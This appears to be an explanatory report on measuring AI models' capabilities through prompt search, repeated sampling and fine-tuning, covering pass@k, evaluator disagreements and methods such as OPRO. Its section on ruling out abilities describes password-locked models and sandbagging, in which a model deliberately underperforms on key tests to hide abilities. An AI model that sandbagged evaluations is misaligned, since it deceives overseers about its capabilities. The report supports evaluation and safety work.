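# Iterative Prompt Resampling as a Way to Measure What AI Models Can Do

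## What a single-prompt test measures

Iterative prompt resampling measures what an AI model can do by looking for the best performance that prompting alone can produce. An evaluator gives the model a task in one wording, scores the result, uses the score to choose new wordings, and repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising. The models are mostly large language models, which take in a text (the prompt) and continue it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

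The method is a form of elicitation, which is any effort after training to bring out a model's best performance on a task, through prompts, tools, more attempts or fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, treats elicitation as part of the measurement. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, evaluators who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate both what the model can do and what a skilled user could get out of it.

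Most published scores come from a simpler procedure, the fixed-prompt evaluation. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, each in fixed wording, and uses a verifier to check whether each attempt succeeded. The verifier may be an answer key, a set of software tests or another model acting as grader. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known test of this kind, built to measure Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The researchers wrote 164 small programming problems. Each prompt gave the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The verifier ran the model's code against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, to check its outputs. In the single-shot test, which allows one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems.

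A score from a single-prompt test depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) objects that public leaderboards typically compare models under "a single static prompt configuration", so each score covers only one way of prompting the model.

### Four things besides the model that move the score

The result of a single-prompt test can depend on how the question is worded. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from six benchmarks, had one model paraphrase them, and kept the paraphrases that other models judged equivalent to the original. They then tested about twenty models on every version. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for 37% of the questions the median model was right in some wordings and wrong in others. The figure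 was 20 to 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and one for tool use. It was 6% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, most of which the models got wrong in every wording. For about 11% of MMLU questions, the median model's result on the benchmark's own wording was the opposite of its result on most of the versions.

The result of a single test also depends on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They ran each of twelve setups ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks, and the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting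 the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but it did not, which Bjarnason and colleagues attribute to rounding, hardware and the way servers batch requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same behaviour in commercial services. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists sources of variation outside the model, including ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors and slow responses from the environment. Scores on a single task can vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on its first run at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third.

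Scores also depend on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and produce before the evaluation stops it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far larger budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, though that figure rests on only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, rose about as much between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medicine) gained about 0.3 points. A small budget therefore lowers scores substantially on some benchmarks and barely at all on others, and evaluators cannot tell which without raising it.

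The verifier can distort a score even when the model performs well. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Gemma-2, on school science questions under 12 prompt templates. Accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under a rigid scoring method that compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. When a second model instead judged whether the answers matched the key, the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring.

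That conclusion holds better for averages than for single questions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers, and correctness still changed with the template on 27% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. A benchmark average can stay almost level while the questions a model gets right change, so testing whether a model can do a given task at all requires looking at individual questions.

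### Notation and a worked example

Let *p(t, x)* be the probability that one attempt at task *t* under prompt *x* satisfies the verifier. The model, temperature, token budget and verifier are fixed, and changing any of them may change *p*.

A prompt's single-shot score is a noisy estimate of the average of *p(t, x)* over the tasks, since each task contributes only a 1 or a 0. Repeated sampling means running the same prompt *k* times and keeping every attempt. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p(t, x)*)^*k*. The third quantity is the best score over the set *X* of prompts that an evaluator can try within some limit on attempts or tokens. For task *t*, this is the largest *p(t, x)* for any *x* in *X*.

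Suppose a task has success probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40% under three prompts.

| Prompt | Success on one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% |
| B | 10% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 99% |

Ten attempts with prompt A produce at least one success about 18% of the time, while a single attempt with prompt C succeeds 40% of the time. Matching one attempt with C would take 26 attempts with A. An evaluator who used only A would report a 2% success rate and, after many attempts, might add that the model occasionally solves the task. These accurate statements would be a poor guide to how the model performs with other prompts.

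The evaluator doesn't know the values in the first column in advance. Finding out that C is the best prompt takes attempts, which also count against the budget. Varying the prompt can help even without knowing which one is best. One attempt with each of the three prompts succeeds at least once 47% of the time, compared with 6% for three attempts with A. But three attempts with C would succeed at least once 78% of the time, so an evaluator who happened to start with C would do better to keep using it.

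With more than one task, the evaluator can look for the one prompt that does best on average or for the best prompt for each task. If one prompt always solves the first of two tasks and never the second, and another does the reverse, the best single prompt scores 50%, while choosing a prompt for each task gives 100%. A reported maximum should therefore state which method was used. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) describes a proposal by Mizrahi and colleagues to report both the maximum and the average over a large set of paraphrased instructions.

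### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The standard measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. One could estimate it by making exactly *k* attempts at each task and counting the tasks with a success, but the result would jump about from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and compute for each task

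pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain nothing but failures.

If 2 of 12 runs succeed and *k* is 5, then 252 of the 792 ways to pick five runs include neither success. The estimated chance of at least one success in five runs is therefore 1 − 252/792, or about 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that calculating it from the observed success rate of 2/12, as 1 − (10/12)^5 or about 0.60, gives an estimate that is too low on average. This happens because underestimating the success rate raises the calculated chance of *k* failures in a row by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers that chance.

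A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which their largest Codex model had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single-attempt test would nearly always record the third as a failure, but a hundred independent attempts would include at least one success about 39% of the time. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

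Pass@k requires a way to recognize a correct answer. With a hundred samples per problem, a further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the chosen answer was a sample that passed the unit tests, but 44.5% when it was the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Pass@k measures whether at least one of k samples is correct, and a user with no verifier may not be able to tell which one it is.

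*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states the other condition, which is that the attempts must be independent draws under the same prompt, with *n* reasonably large relative to *k*. A procedure that rewrites the prompt after each failure does not produce such draws. Its tenth attempt uses a prompt written only because the first nine failed, so the attempts are not interchangeable and the formula does not apply. A fixed set of paraphrases is easier to handle. Faghih and colleagues define a counterpart, Access@k, for *k* attempts in independently drawn wordings. In trials with four models, five wordings scored 1.1 to 9.7 points higher than five samples of one wording in 11 of 12 settings.

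### Names for the search

The literature has no settled name for drawing prompts, scoring them and drawing again. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) call their version "iterative Monte Carlo search" and describe "resampling" the set of candidate prompts. Aali and colleagues use "automatic prompt optimization", which covers all methods that treat the choice of prompt as an optimization problem. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) use "iterative prompt refinement" and list it separately from repeated sampling.

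These names refer to somewhat different methods. Zhou and colleagues look for the one instruction with the best average score across a dataset. Wei and colleagues look for the best result on each task, revising the prompt after each failed attempt until the model solves the task or the attempts run out. This report uses "prompt search" for any procedure that tries many prompts and selects among them by score. "Prompt resampling" means drawing new prompts for the same task, and it is iterative when earlier results shape the next draw.

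### Successes and failures do not weigh the same

One valid success shows that a successful prompt exists, but no number of failures is enough by itself to show that every prompt would fail, because the evaluator has tried only some prompts.

A success is valid only if the verifier judged it correctly and the prompt did not give the answer away. Even a valid success does not show that *p(t, x)* is large. A model that draws its tokens at random will eventually produce almost any text, so knowing that a success is possible is of little use without knowing how many attempts it took.

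Failures carry information about the prompt that produced them. In the example, ten failures in a row happen 82% of the time with prompt A, 35% of the time with B, and less than 1% of the time with C. An evaluator who sees ten failures can be fairly sure that the prompt is not as good as C. But if the prompt was A, ten failures were likely, and C had not been tried. The pass@k estimate doesn't reflect this possibility. It is exactly zero when there are no successes, even though a prompt with a 10% success rate will produce twelve straight failures 28% of the time.

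Faghih and colleagues apply the same caution to their labels. They call a question "absent" for a model when the model fails on every wording tested, but add that this may not hold for all wordings. Testing more wordings can only move questions out of that category. Token budgets have a similar limitation. If the score is still rising when the evaluation stops, the reported figure is a lower bound, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts it. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short cybersecurity exercises produced no success until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but McFadyen and colleagues treat even their flat curves as specific to their protocol, since other tools or another way of dividing the budget might change them. Concluding that a model would fail under any prompt because it failed under the tested ones requires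 a further assumption about how the tested prompts relate to the untested ones.

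## Four views of what prompt search shows

Evaluators broadly agree that a model's failure on the prompts they tried does not prove it would fail on every prompt, but they disagree about what to do next. Some want to search harder for a good prompt before reporting a result. Others think prompting can never settle whether some prompt would work, and prefer to retrain the model. A third group distrusts the best result of a search and would rather report how a model does across many ordinary prompts. A fourth view is that wording matters less as models improve, while the token budget matters more. Several organisations hold parts of more than one of these views.

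### Evaluators should search because users will

The argument for prompt search goes back at least to the summer of 2020, when OpenAI gave outsiders early access to GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks from a written prompt without further training. Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher, posted a reminder for its users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." On 18 July, a commenter copied it into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion thread. Branwen added that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, another prompt or setting had nearly always worked eventually, so the user was at fault. A blog post from the same month, *GPT-3* (2020), also concludes that a failure shows only that the prompt did not work.

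Branwen compared the problem to giving a child an IQ test. A child can hardly get a high score by accident, but a child who is bored or dislikes the examiner can easily get a low one, so a low score means little until the examiner has ruled out such causes. Branwen wanted critics of GPT-3 to rule out similar causes, such as a badly written prompt, a context window that was too small, unlucky sampling and the way the software splits words into tokens, before claiming that language models could not do something.

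Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have a more practical reason to search. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, notes in its elicitation guidelines that users of a widely available model may try many approaches, and that it is hard to put a limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. If an evaluator tries ten prompts and users try a million, the users will probably find better ones. An evaluator who wants to know what will happen after release therefore has to do some of that searching beforehand.

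Another of METR's reasons is that a developer could cheat by adjusting a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of its underlying ability. This is harder when the evaluator actively looks for ways to make the model succeed.

METR asks evaluators to sort failures by how easily someone could fix them, rather than to find the best possible prompt. Some failures are spurious. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. Evaluators should fix these even in the final test, or count the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome these on a development set (the tasks they use for tuning), but any that recur on the separate test set still count as failures. A third kind comes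 from habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens before it finishes. Evaluators may either patch these failures in the final test or try to fix them on the development set and accept what remains.

The resulting score estimates what a moderate amount of further work would achieve, without the evaluator doing all of it. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them.

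How hard an evaluator should search depends on whose behaviour they want to anticipate. AISI notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their computing power and their knowledge of the subject, which they need both to write good prompts and to judge the answers. A short search might stand in for a casual user and a long one for a well-funded group. AISI also hopes that elicitation experiments can help forecast what future models will do, presumably because a later model may do on a plain request what now takes a lot of effort to elicit. The best-practice document for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments as part of designing and running a test.

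Researchers who rank models have a separate reason to search for prompts. A fixed prompt may suit one model and not another, so the ranking partly reflects the choice of prompt. Aali and colleagues therefore optimize the prompts first to make the comparison fair. This reason for searching doesn't depend on any claim about what users will try.

### Prompting cannot rule an ability out

A developer who tests for dangerous abilities usually hopes to show that the model lacks them, which is the result a prompt search is least able to support. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) use two informal definitions to explain why. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it does so under at least one reasonable prompt, meaning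 one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single words from French into English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the model then only has to look the words up.

Under these definitions, an evaluator who wants to show that a model lacks a capability must know that every reasonable prompt gives poor results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to test. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from an evaluator if a successful prompt exists but the evaluator does not know it. To study such cases, they trained models to show an ability only after a password. An iterative search may not find the password, because it improves prompts by following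 small rises in the score, and a nearly correct password may work no better than a random word.

Fine-tuning lets an evaluator test a model without guessing the right words for a prompt. The evaluator adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by training it on examples of good answers or by rewarding good answers it produces. If the model performs well after training on only a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already, because so little training is unlikely to have taught it.

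Fine-tuning can also miss abilities, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. Training by reward works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer to reward. Training on examples may not carry over to new tasks, and people may be unable to write good examples if the model's hidden ability exceeds their own. Fine-tuning also doesn't measure how much tools would improve performance. Still, the case for fine-tuning requires only that it find some abilities that prompting misses.

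Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes circumstances in which prompting would be enough. Redwood is an AI safety organisation where Greenblatt and Roger worked at the time of their paper. Its argument applies to a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without also training it to refuse harmful ones. The developer has to establish three things:

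1. The developer has listed the plausible reasons why the model might do worse in the test than it could. Redwood's list includes sandbagging, a remaining reluctance to do harm, and a habit of imitating people, which could lead the model to answer as a person would when another approach would work better.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these tendencies. This is likely for any tendency that also appears during that training. A reluctance to do harm would probably appear if the training included some dangerous tasks, and the training would then correct it.
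3. The tendencies that might survive are unlikely. Sandbagging is the main worry here, because a model could underperform on only a few important tests and behave normally in training.

For the third step, a developer could check whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Redwood points out that sandbagging on a few tasks is easier to notice, while sandbagging on many gives training more chances to remove it. The post's author did not think the models of the time could sandbag in such a targeted way, and concluded that prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. Developers would have to repeat that judgement for each more capable model.

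The argument deals better with a model's unwillingness than with poor prompts. A fully cooperative model may still fail because the evaluator has not thought of an approach that suits it. Redwood Research warns that the best strategies for a model can be hard to guess and may differ from those that people use. The three steps also concern how the model might behave by itself, and Redwood treats separately what skilled users could get the model to do. So even when all three steps hold, the evaluator still has a reason to search for better prompts.

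### The best prompt is not a typical prompt

A prompt search can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt has a 50% chance of success on each question. If the results are independent, the scores will vary by chance, and the best prompt will score about 62 or 63%. An evaluator who mistakes that luck for a better prompt will overestimate the model, because the same prompt would score about 50% on new questions.

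A search can also let the evaluator's knowledge into the answer. Someone who rewrites a prompt after each failure will naturally add hints about what went wrong. After enough rounds, the prompt may contain much of the solution, in which case a success reflects the evaluator's knowledge as much as the model's ability.

Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, propose estimating a model's performance across a large set of prompts instead of looking for a single prompt to evaluate with. They start with a set of prompt templates, each of which puts every question in a standard format. Let *Y_ij* be 1 if the model answers question *j* correctly under template *i*, and 0 otherwise. With *J* questions, the score of template *i* is

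*S_i* = (*Y_i1* + *Y_i2* + … + *Y_iJ*) / *J*

The researchers then look at the distribution of scores. The median describes typical performance. The 95% quantile, which only about one template in twenty exceeds, can represent what an expert at writing prompts would achieve, and the 5% quantile what a user who knows little about prompting would achieve. For the three prompts in the earlier example, the median success rate is 10% and the maximum is 40%, so a reader who sees only the maximum would expect far too much from an ordinary request.

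Testing every template on every question takes a lot of computation, so Polo and colleagues test a small share of the combinations and estimate the rest. They borrow a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. They model the probability of a correct answer as σ(*θ_i* − *β_j*), where *θ_i* measures how well the template works, *β_j* measures how difficult the question is, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. They sample all templates about equally often, and do the same for questions, so that they can estimate both sets of values and predict the missing results.

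The formula assumes that if a template is better for one question, it is better for all of them. Hua and colleagues found that the questions a model gets right can change with the template even when its average score barely changes. The method is therefore better suited to estimating average scores than to finding out whether some prompt would solve a particular task.

The quantiles also depend on which templates the researchers chose. If all the templates paraphrase a simple instruction, the 95% quantile shows what a lucky paraphrase achieves, but an expert might write a very different prompt. The spread of scores is a good guide to ordinary use if the templates resemble what ordinary users write. It is a weaker guide to what a determined user could achieve, because that user can keep revising prompts beyond the original set.

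### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "can". The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin begin with a definition that they think most machine-learning researchers already use: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions. The conditions include the prompt and settings such as temperature. So, as Branwen said, a failure under one prompt doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

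The word "reliably" rules out lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin point out that without it, even a program that picks every token at random would count as able to do almost anything.

They think that even reliable success can be misleading. Their example is Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He might be right every time because he has memorised the label of each vase, or because he sorts by condition and the forgeries happen to be in the worst condition. He cannot detect forgeries in either case. Prompts can produce similar coincidences. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. Branwen's remark therefore needs a qualification, since a sample proves the presence of knowledge only when that knowledge produced it.

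Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds across different instances of the task when it tries. A model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which doesn't imply conscious intention. One test for trying is to change the input and check whether the answer changes only when it should. Replacing 23 with 24 in the sum should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with "plus" should not. The model instructed to answer 57 fails because it would still answer 57 after the numbers changed. An evaluator would discard outputs that fail the test and count successes among the rest.

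This helps explain why a better prompt raises a score. Worked examples may show the model which task to attempt, and an instruction to reason step by step may make success more likely once the model attempts it. Both bring out an ability the model already has. A prompt that contains the answer also raises the score, but the test should detect this.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis largely favours searching for good prompts. On their account, a model needs only one suitable set of conditions to have an ability, so poor results under typical prompts are not evidence that it lacks the ability. When comparing models, they would give each model the conditions that suit it best. They share the concern about luck and coincidence, so they require success across many instances of a task, and a search that solves one problem once is not enough. They treat a fine-tuned model as a different model, but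 they accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence about the original and might be a practical substitute for a long search.

They also allow narrower claims. To measure what a model can do inside a particular product, the evaluator should vary only what the user controls, usually the prompt, and use questions like those real users will ask. Results under ordinary prompts matter more for such claims.

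The analysis is less useful when a search fails, because an evaluator can try only some of the possible conditions. The test for trying requires a model's answer to stay the same when a rewording leaves the task unchanged, but Faghih and colleagues found many questions on which the answer changes. If applied strictly, the test would discard genuine attempts by models that are sensitive to wording. Harding and Sharadin do not regard it as the only possible test, and suggest that researchers may sometimes need to look at the computation inside the model.

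### Wording may matter less and the token budget more

Branwen was writing about a model that had no special training in following instructions. Later models have that training, so a plain request may bring out most of what an elaborate prompt would. If so, the success rate varies little between sensible prompts, and an evaluator would gain more from letting the model work longer than from improving the wording.

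Khan (2025) argues in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* that more capable models need simpler prompts. Khan, an independent researcher, gave school mathematics problems to three OpenAI models. One prompt asked the model to think step by step. A longer one told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and to ignore outside common sense. The longer prompt worked better on the two older models and worse on GPT-5.

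Khan attributes this to the kinds of mistakes the models made. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. With the short prompt, GPT-4o reduced the number of guests to allow for the absences and then multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice. The longer prompt prevented that mistake by making the model take the words literally. According to Khan, GPT-5 did not need the longer prompt's rules, and they made it too literal.

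Wording may still matter, since an evaluator who used only the longer prompt would have underestimated GPT-5. The evidence is thin because Khan used one benchmark, ran each problem once per prompt, and tested the older models on only 100 problems. The paper lists the GPT-5 version as a preview dated October 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it is unclear which model Khan tested.

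The claim about token budgets has different supporters, notably AISI. A long task may require a model to read files, write a program, test it and correct the errors, and no wording will help if the evaluation stops halfway. METR counts a run that ends early because of an incorrect token limit as a spurious failure. AISI still considers wording, and its protocol for its own evaluators includes trying every prompting technique that could improve performance.

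Wording and budget also affect each other. A model that submits its first answer gains nothing from a larger budget. One of METR's suggested fixes is to tell the model how many tokens remain and remind it to check its work. So an evaluator who raises the budget may also have to change the prompt before the extra tokens make any difference.

### Where the views agree and where they part

Some of these disagreements disappear once the evaluator has a specific question. A developer worried about a skilled attacker needs to know the best result someone could obtain, while a company launching a customer-service tool needs to know how the model responds to people who have never thought about prompts. The distribution that Polo and colleagues estimate covers both cases.

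In practice, evaluators also combine the methods. METR asks for basic fine-tuning as well as better prompts and tools, and suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model. It shares the concern about lucky results, and its warning signs include successes on very hard tasks, large differences between runs of the same task, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set. The claim that wording matters less also fits with the proposal to report the spread. If it is true, the spread across sensible prompts should shrink with each generation of models, bringing the best and typical results closer together.

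The remaining disagreements depend largely on six points:

- *The size of the gain from better prompts.* Searching first is worth the cost only if a good search does much better than a plain, sensible prompt. Khan's argument suggests that elaborate prompts will add less as models improve, or even do harm.
- *Rewriting compared with retrying.* A search changes the wording, but it also gives the model more attempts. If fifty attempts with one prompt succeed as often as one attempt with each of fifty prompts, the new wording added nothing.
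- *Forecasting.* Users will make far more attempts than any evaluator can. A limited search can stand in for theirs only if the evaluator can predict from the results so far how often later attempts will succeed.
- *False successes.* If checks on new questions remove most of the lucky results and leaked answers, the best result of a search is informative. If they don't, the median across ordinary prompts is safer to report.
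- *Hidden abilities.* If fine-tuning often brings out abilities that a thorough prompt search missed, a failed search is weak evidence that the ability is absent.
- *The grounds for an upper bound.* Redwood would have the developer rule out each reason for underperformance. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have another team try. Those who stress the token budget would look for a score that has stopped rising. All of these make it more plausible that the model can do no better, but each depends on assumptions about prompts or methods that nobody has tried.

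## How prompts are generated, scored and revised

Most prompt searches run the same loop, with a language model, or sometimes a person, proposing the prompts.

```
prompts ← a few starting prompts
repeat
    run the model with each new prompt on some development tasks
    score the attempts with the verifier
    keep some of the prompts, with their results
    propose new prompts, using those results
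until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising
choose the prompt with the best development score
run that prompt once on the test tasks and report the score
```

The last line keeps the test tasks out of the search, so luck that helped a prompt score best on the development tasks doesn't raise its test score.

The model that writes the prompts, here called the proposer, may be the model under test or a different one. The designer of a search must also decide what to show the proposer from earlier attempts, how many tasks to try each prompt on, how to keep the prompts varied, and when to stop.

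### A small search worked by hand

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can find the date of a meeting in an email. The development set has eight emails. The only date in emails 1 and 2 is the meeting date. Emails 3 to 5 also contain the email's own date. Emails 6 to 8 give the email's date, then a phrase such as "a week on Friday" for the meeting date. The model attempts each email once with each prompt. The scores in this example are invented.

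| Round | Prompt | Emails solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1. Give the date of the meeting. | 1, 2 | 2/8 |
| 1 | 2. Give the date of the meeting, not the date of the email. | 1–5 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 3. Count forward from the date of the email to find the meeting. | 6–8 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 4. Read the email twice, then give the date of the meeting. | 1–4 | 4/8 |
| 2 | 5. Give the date of the meeting, not the date of the email. If there is only a phrase like "a week on Friday", count forward from the date of the email. | 1–4, 6–8 | 7/8 |
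| 2 | 6. If the email has no date for the meeting, count forward from the date of the email. | 1, 2, 6–8 | 5/8 |

After the first round, the evaluator chooses which prompts to build on. Prompts 2 and 4 score highest, but prompt 4 solves no email that prompt 2 doesn't. Prompt 3 scores lower but is the only one that works on emails 6 to 8. So the evaluator keeps prompts 2 and 3, and the proposer reads their failures and revises each one. Prompt 5 combines the advice of both and solves seven emails, although it fails on email 5, which prompt 2 solved.

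The evaluator stops there and tests prompts 1 and 5 on 40 new emails. The model finds the date in 12 of them (30%) with prompt 1 and in 30 (75%) with prompt 5. The search took 48 attempts. The evaluator can now report that the model finds the date in about 75% of such emails when it has a suitable prompt. The search doesn't show that 75% is the model's limit, since a third round might have produced a prompt that also worked on email 5.

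### Drawing many prompts and keeping the best

The simplest search asks a language model for many prompts and tests them all. In Automatic Prompt Engineer, Zhou and colleagues show the model a few inputs with their correct outputs and ask what instruction could have produced those outputs. They draw 50 instructions by default and keep the one that scores best. Drawing more instructions helped, with diminishing returns, and the best of 64 did about as well as an instruction written by a person. Larger models wrote better instructions on average, but small models also wrote some good ones if the researchers drew enough.

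Zhou and colleagues compared scoring an instruction by the number of correct answers with scoring it by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The number of correct answers was better at predicting which instructions would do well on new tasks. The probability can separate two instructions even when the model fails with both, so it ought to help a search that starts from bad instructions.

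Zhou and colleagues also tried the iterative version, in which they dropped the low-scoring instructions after each round and asked a model for variations on the rest. The pool's overall quality improved but levelled off after about three rounds, and the best instruction usually stayed the same. In a comparison on six tasks, the extra rounds helped slightly where the first set of instructions had done worse than human-written ones, and made little difference elsewhere. The default method therefore omits them.

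An evaluator who wants the model's best performance benefits from a better pool only if the top score rises too. It didn't rise, and a likely reason is that a variation with the same meaning leaves out whatever the original left out. In the email example, no rewording of prompt 2 would tell the model what to do with "a week on Friday".

### Showing the proposer earlier scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the proposer more information in OPRO, the method introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. OPRO shows the proposer the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, along with three example questions, and prompts it to write a new instruction that will score higher. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reproduces part of such a list for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which "The number asked for is" scores 39, "The answer is" scores 51, and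 "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. The proposer can pick up what the better instructions have in common without being told why they work.

Yang and colleagues sample eight new instructions at each step. In one run, they tested the instructions on a version of Google's PaLM 2-L that had not been trained to follow instructions. The search began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training questions. By the sixth step, it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%.

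To check whether the list of scores helped, they also generated 50 instructions at once without it. The best was still "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. The search that used the list had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, after generating a similar number of instructions.

This seems to conflict with what Zhou and colleagues found about extra rounds, though the difference between the models may explain part of it. They tested InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so a sensible instruction was likely to work at once. PaLM 2-L was much less predictable. It scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". A proposer could hardly guess that without seeing scores. OPRO's lead over a single large draw was smaller,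 at 84.5% to 80.0%, on sports questions with an instruction-trained model.

A prompt that works well on one model can work badly on another. The search by Zhou and colleagues found a prompt that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way". InstructGPT scored 43.0% on GSM8K with this prompt and 40.7% with "Let's think step by step". But when Yang and colleagues tried both on PaLM 2-L, it scored 58.8% with the new prompt and 71.8% with the old one. An evaluator who has the best prompt for an earlier model therefore still needs to search for the best one for a new model.

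OPRO gets its variety from the proposer's temperature, and a temperature of 1 worked best. At 0 or 0.5, the proposer often repeated one instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 or 2 it more often ignored the list of earlier instructions. For a fixed total number of instructions, generating eight per step worked better than 1, 2, 4 or 16. With fewer per step, one poor instruction can mislead the search, and with more, the proposer has fewer steps in which to use earlier results.

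### Choosing worked examples as well as instructions

A prompt can also include worked examples of the task. DSPy, a framework for building programs from language model calls, has optimizers that search for good examples. Aali and colleagues used two of these optimizers.

The first, BFRS, leaves the instruction unchanged. It runs the model on training questions and saves the attempts that score well. It then inserts random sets of these attempts into the prompt as examples, tests each set on separate validation questions, and returns the best set. Aali and colleagues allowed up to three examples per prompt and 16 trials.

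The second, MIPROv2, searches for instructions and examples together. Its proposer reads a summary of the dataset, a description of the program, some successful attempts and the results of earlier trials, and then writes candidate instructions. Each trial pairs an instruction with a set of examples. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples would make a hundred possible pairs, but Aali and colleagues allowed only 13 trials. MIPROv2 therefore fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict which pairs are worth trying next.

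Both optimizers take their examples from the model's own successes. This limits how much outside knowledge gets into the prompt, but a task that the model always fails can't supply an example. An evaluator who suspects that a model has an ability it hasn't yet shown may therefore have no successes to start from. The search then depends on finding an instruction that works, or on examples from easier tasks that happen to help with the harder one.

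### Revising prompts from a record of the attempt

A prompt's score shows how often it failed but not why, which the text of an attempt may show. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces the instructions that two methods, OPRO and PE2, give their proposers. OPRO's proposer gets old prompts and their scores. PE2's proposer gets questions that the model answered wrongly, with the wrong and right answers, and has to explain how the current prompt could have led to the mistakes.

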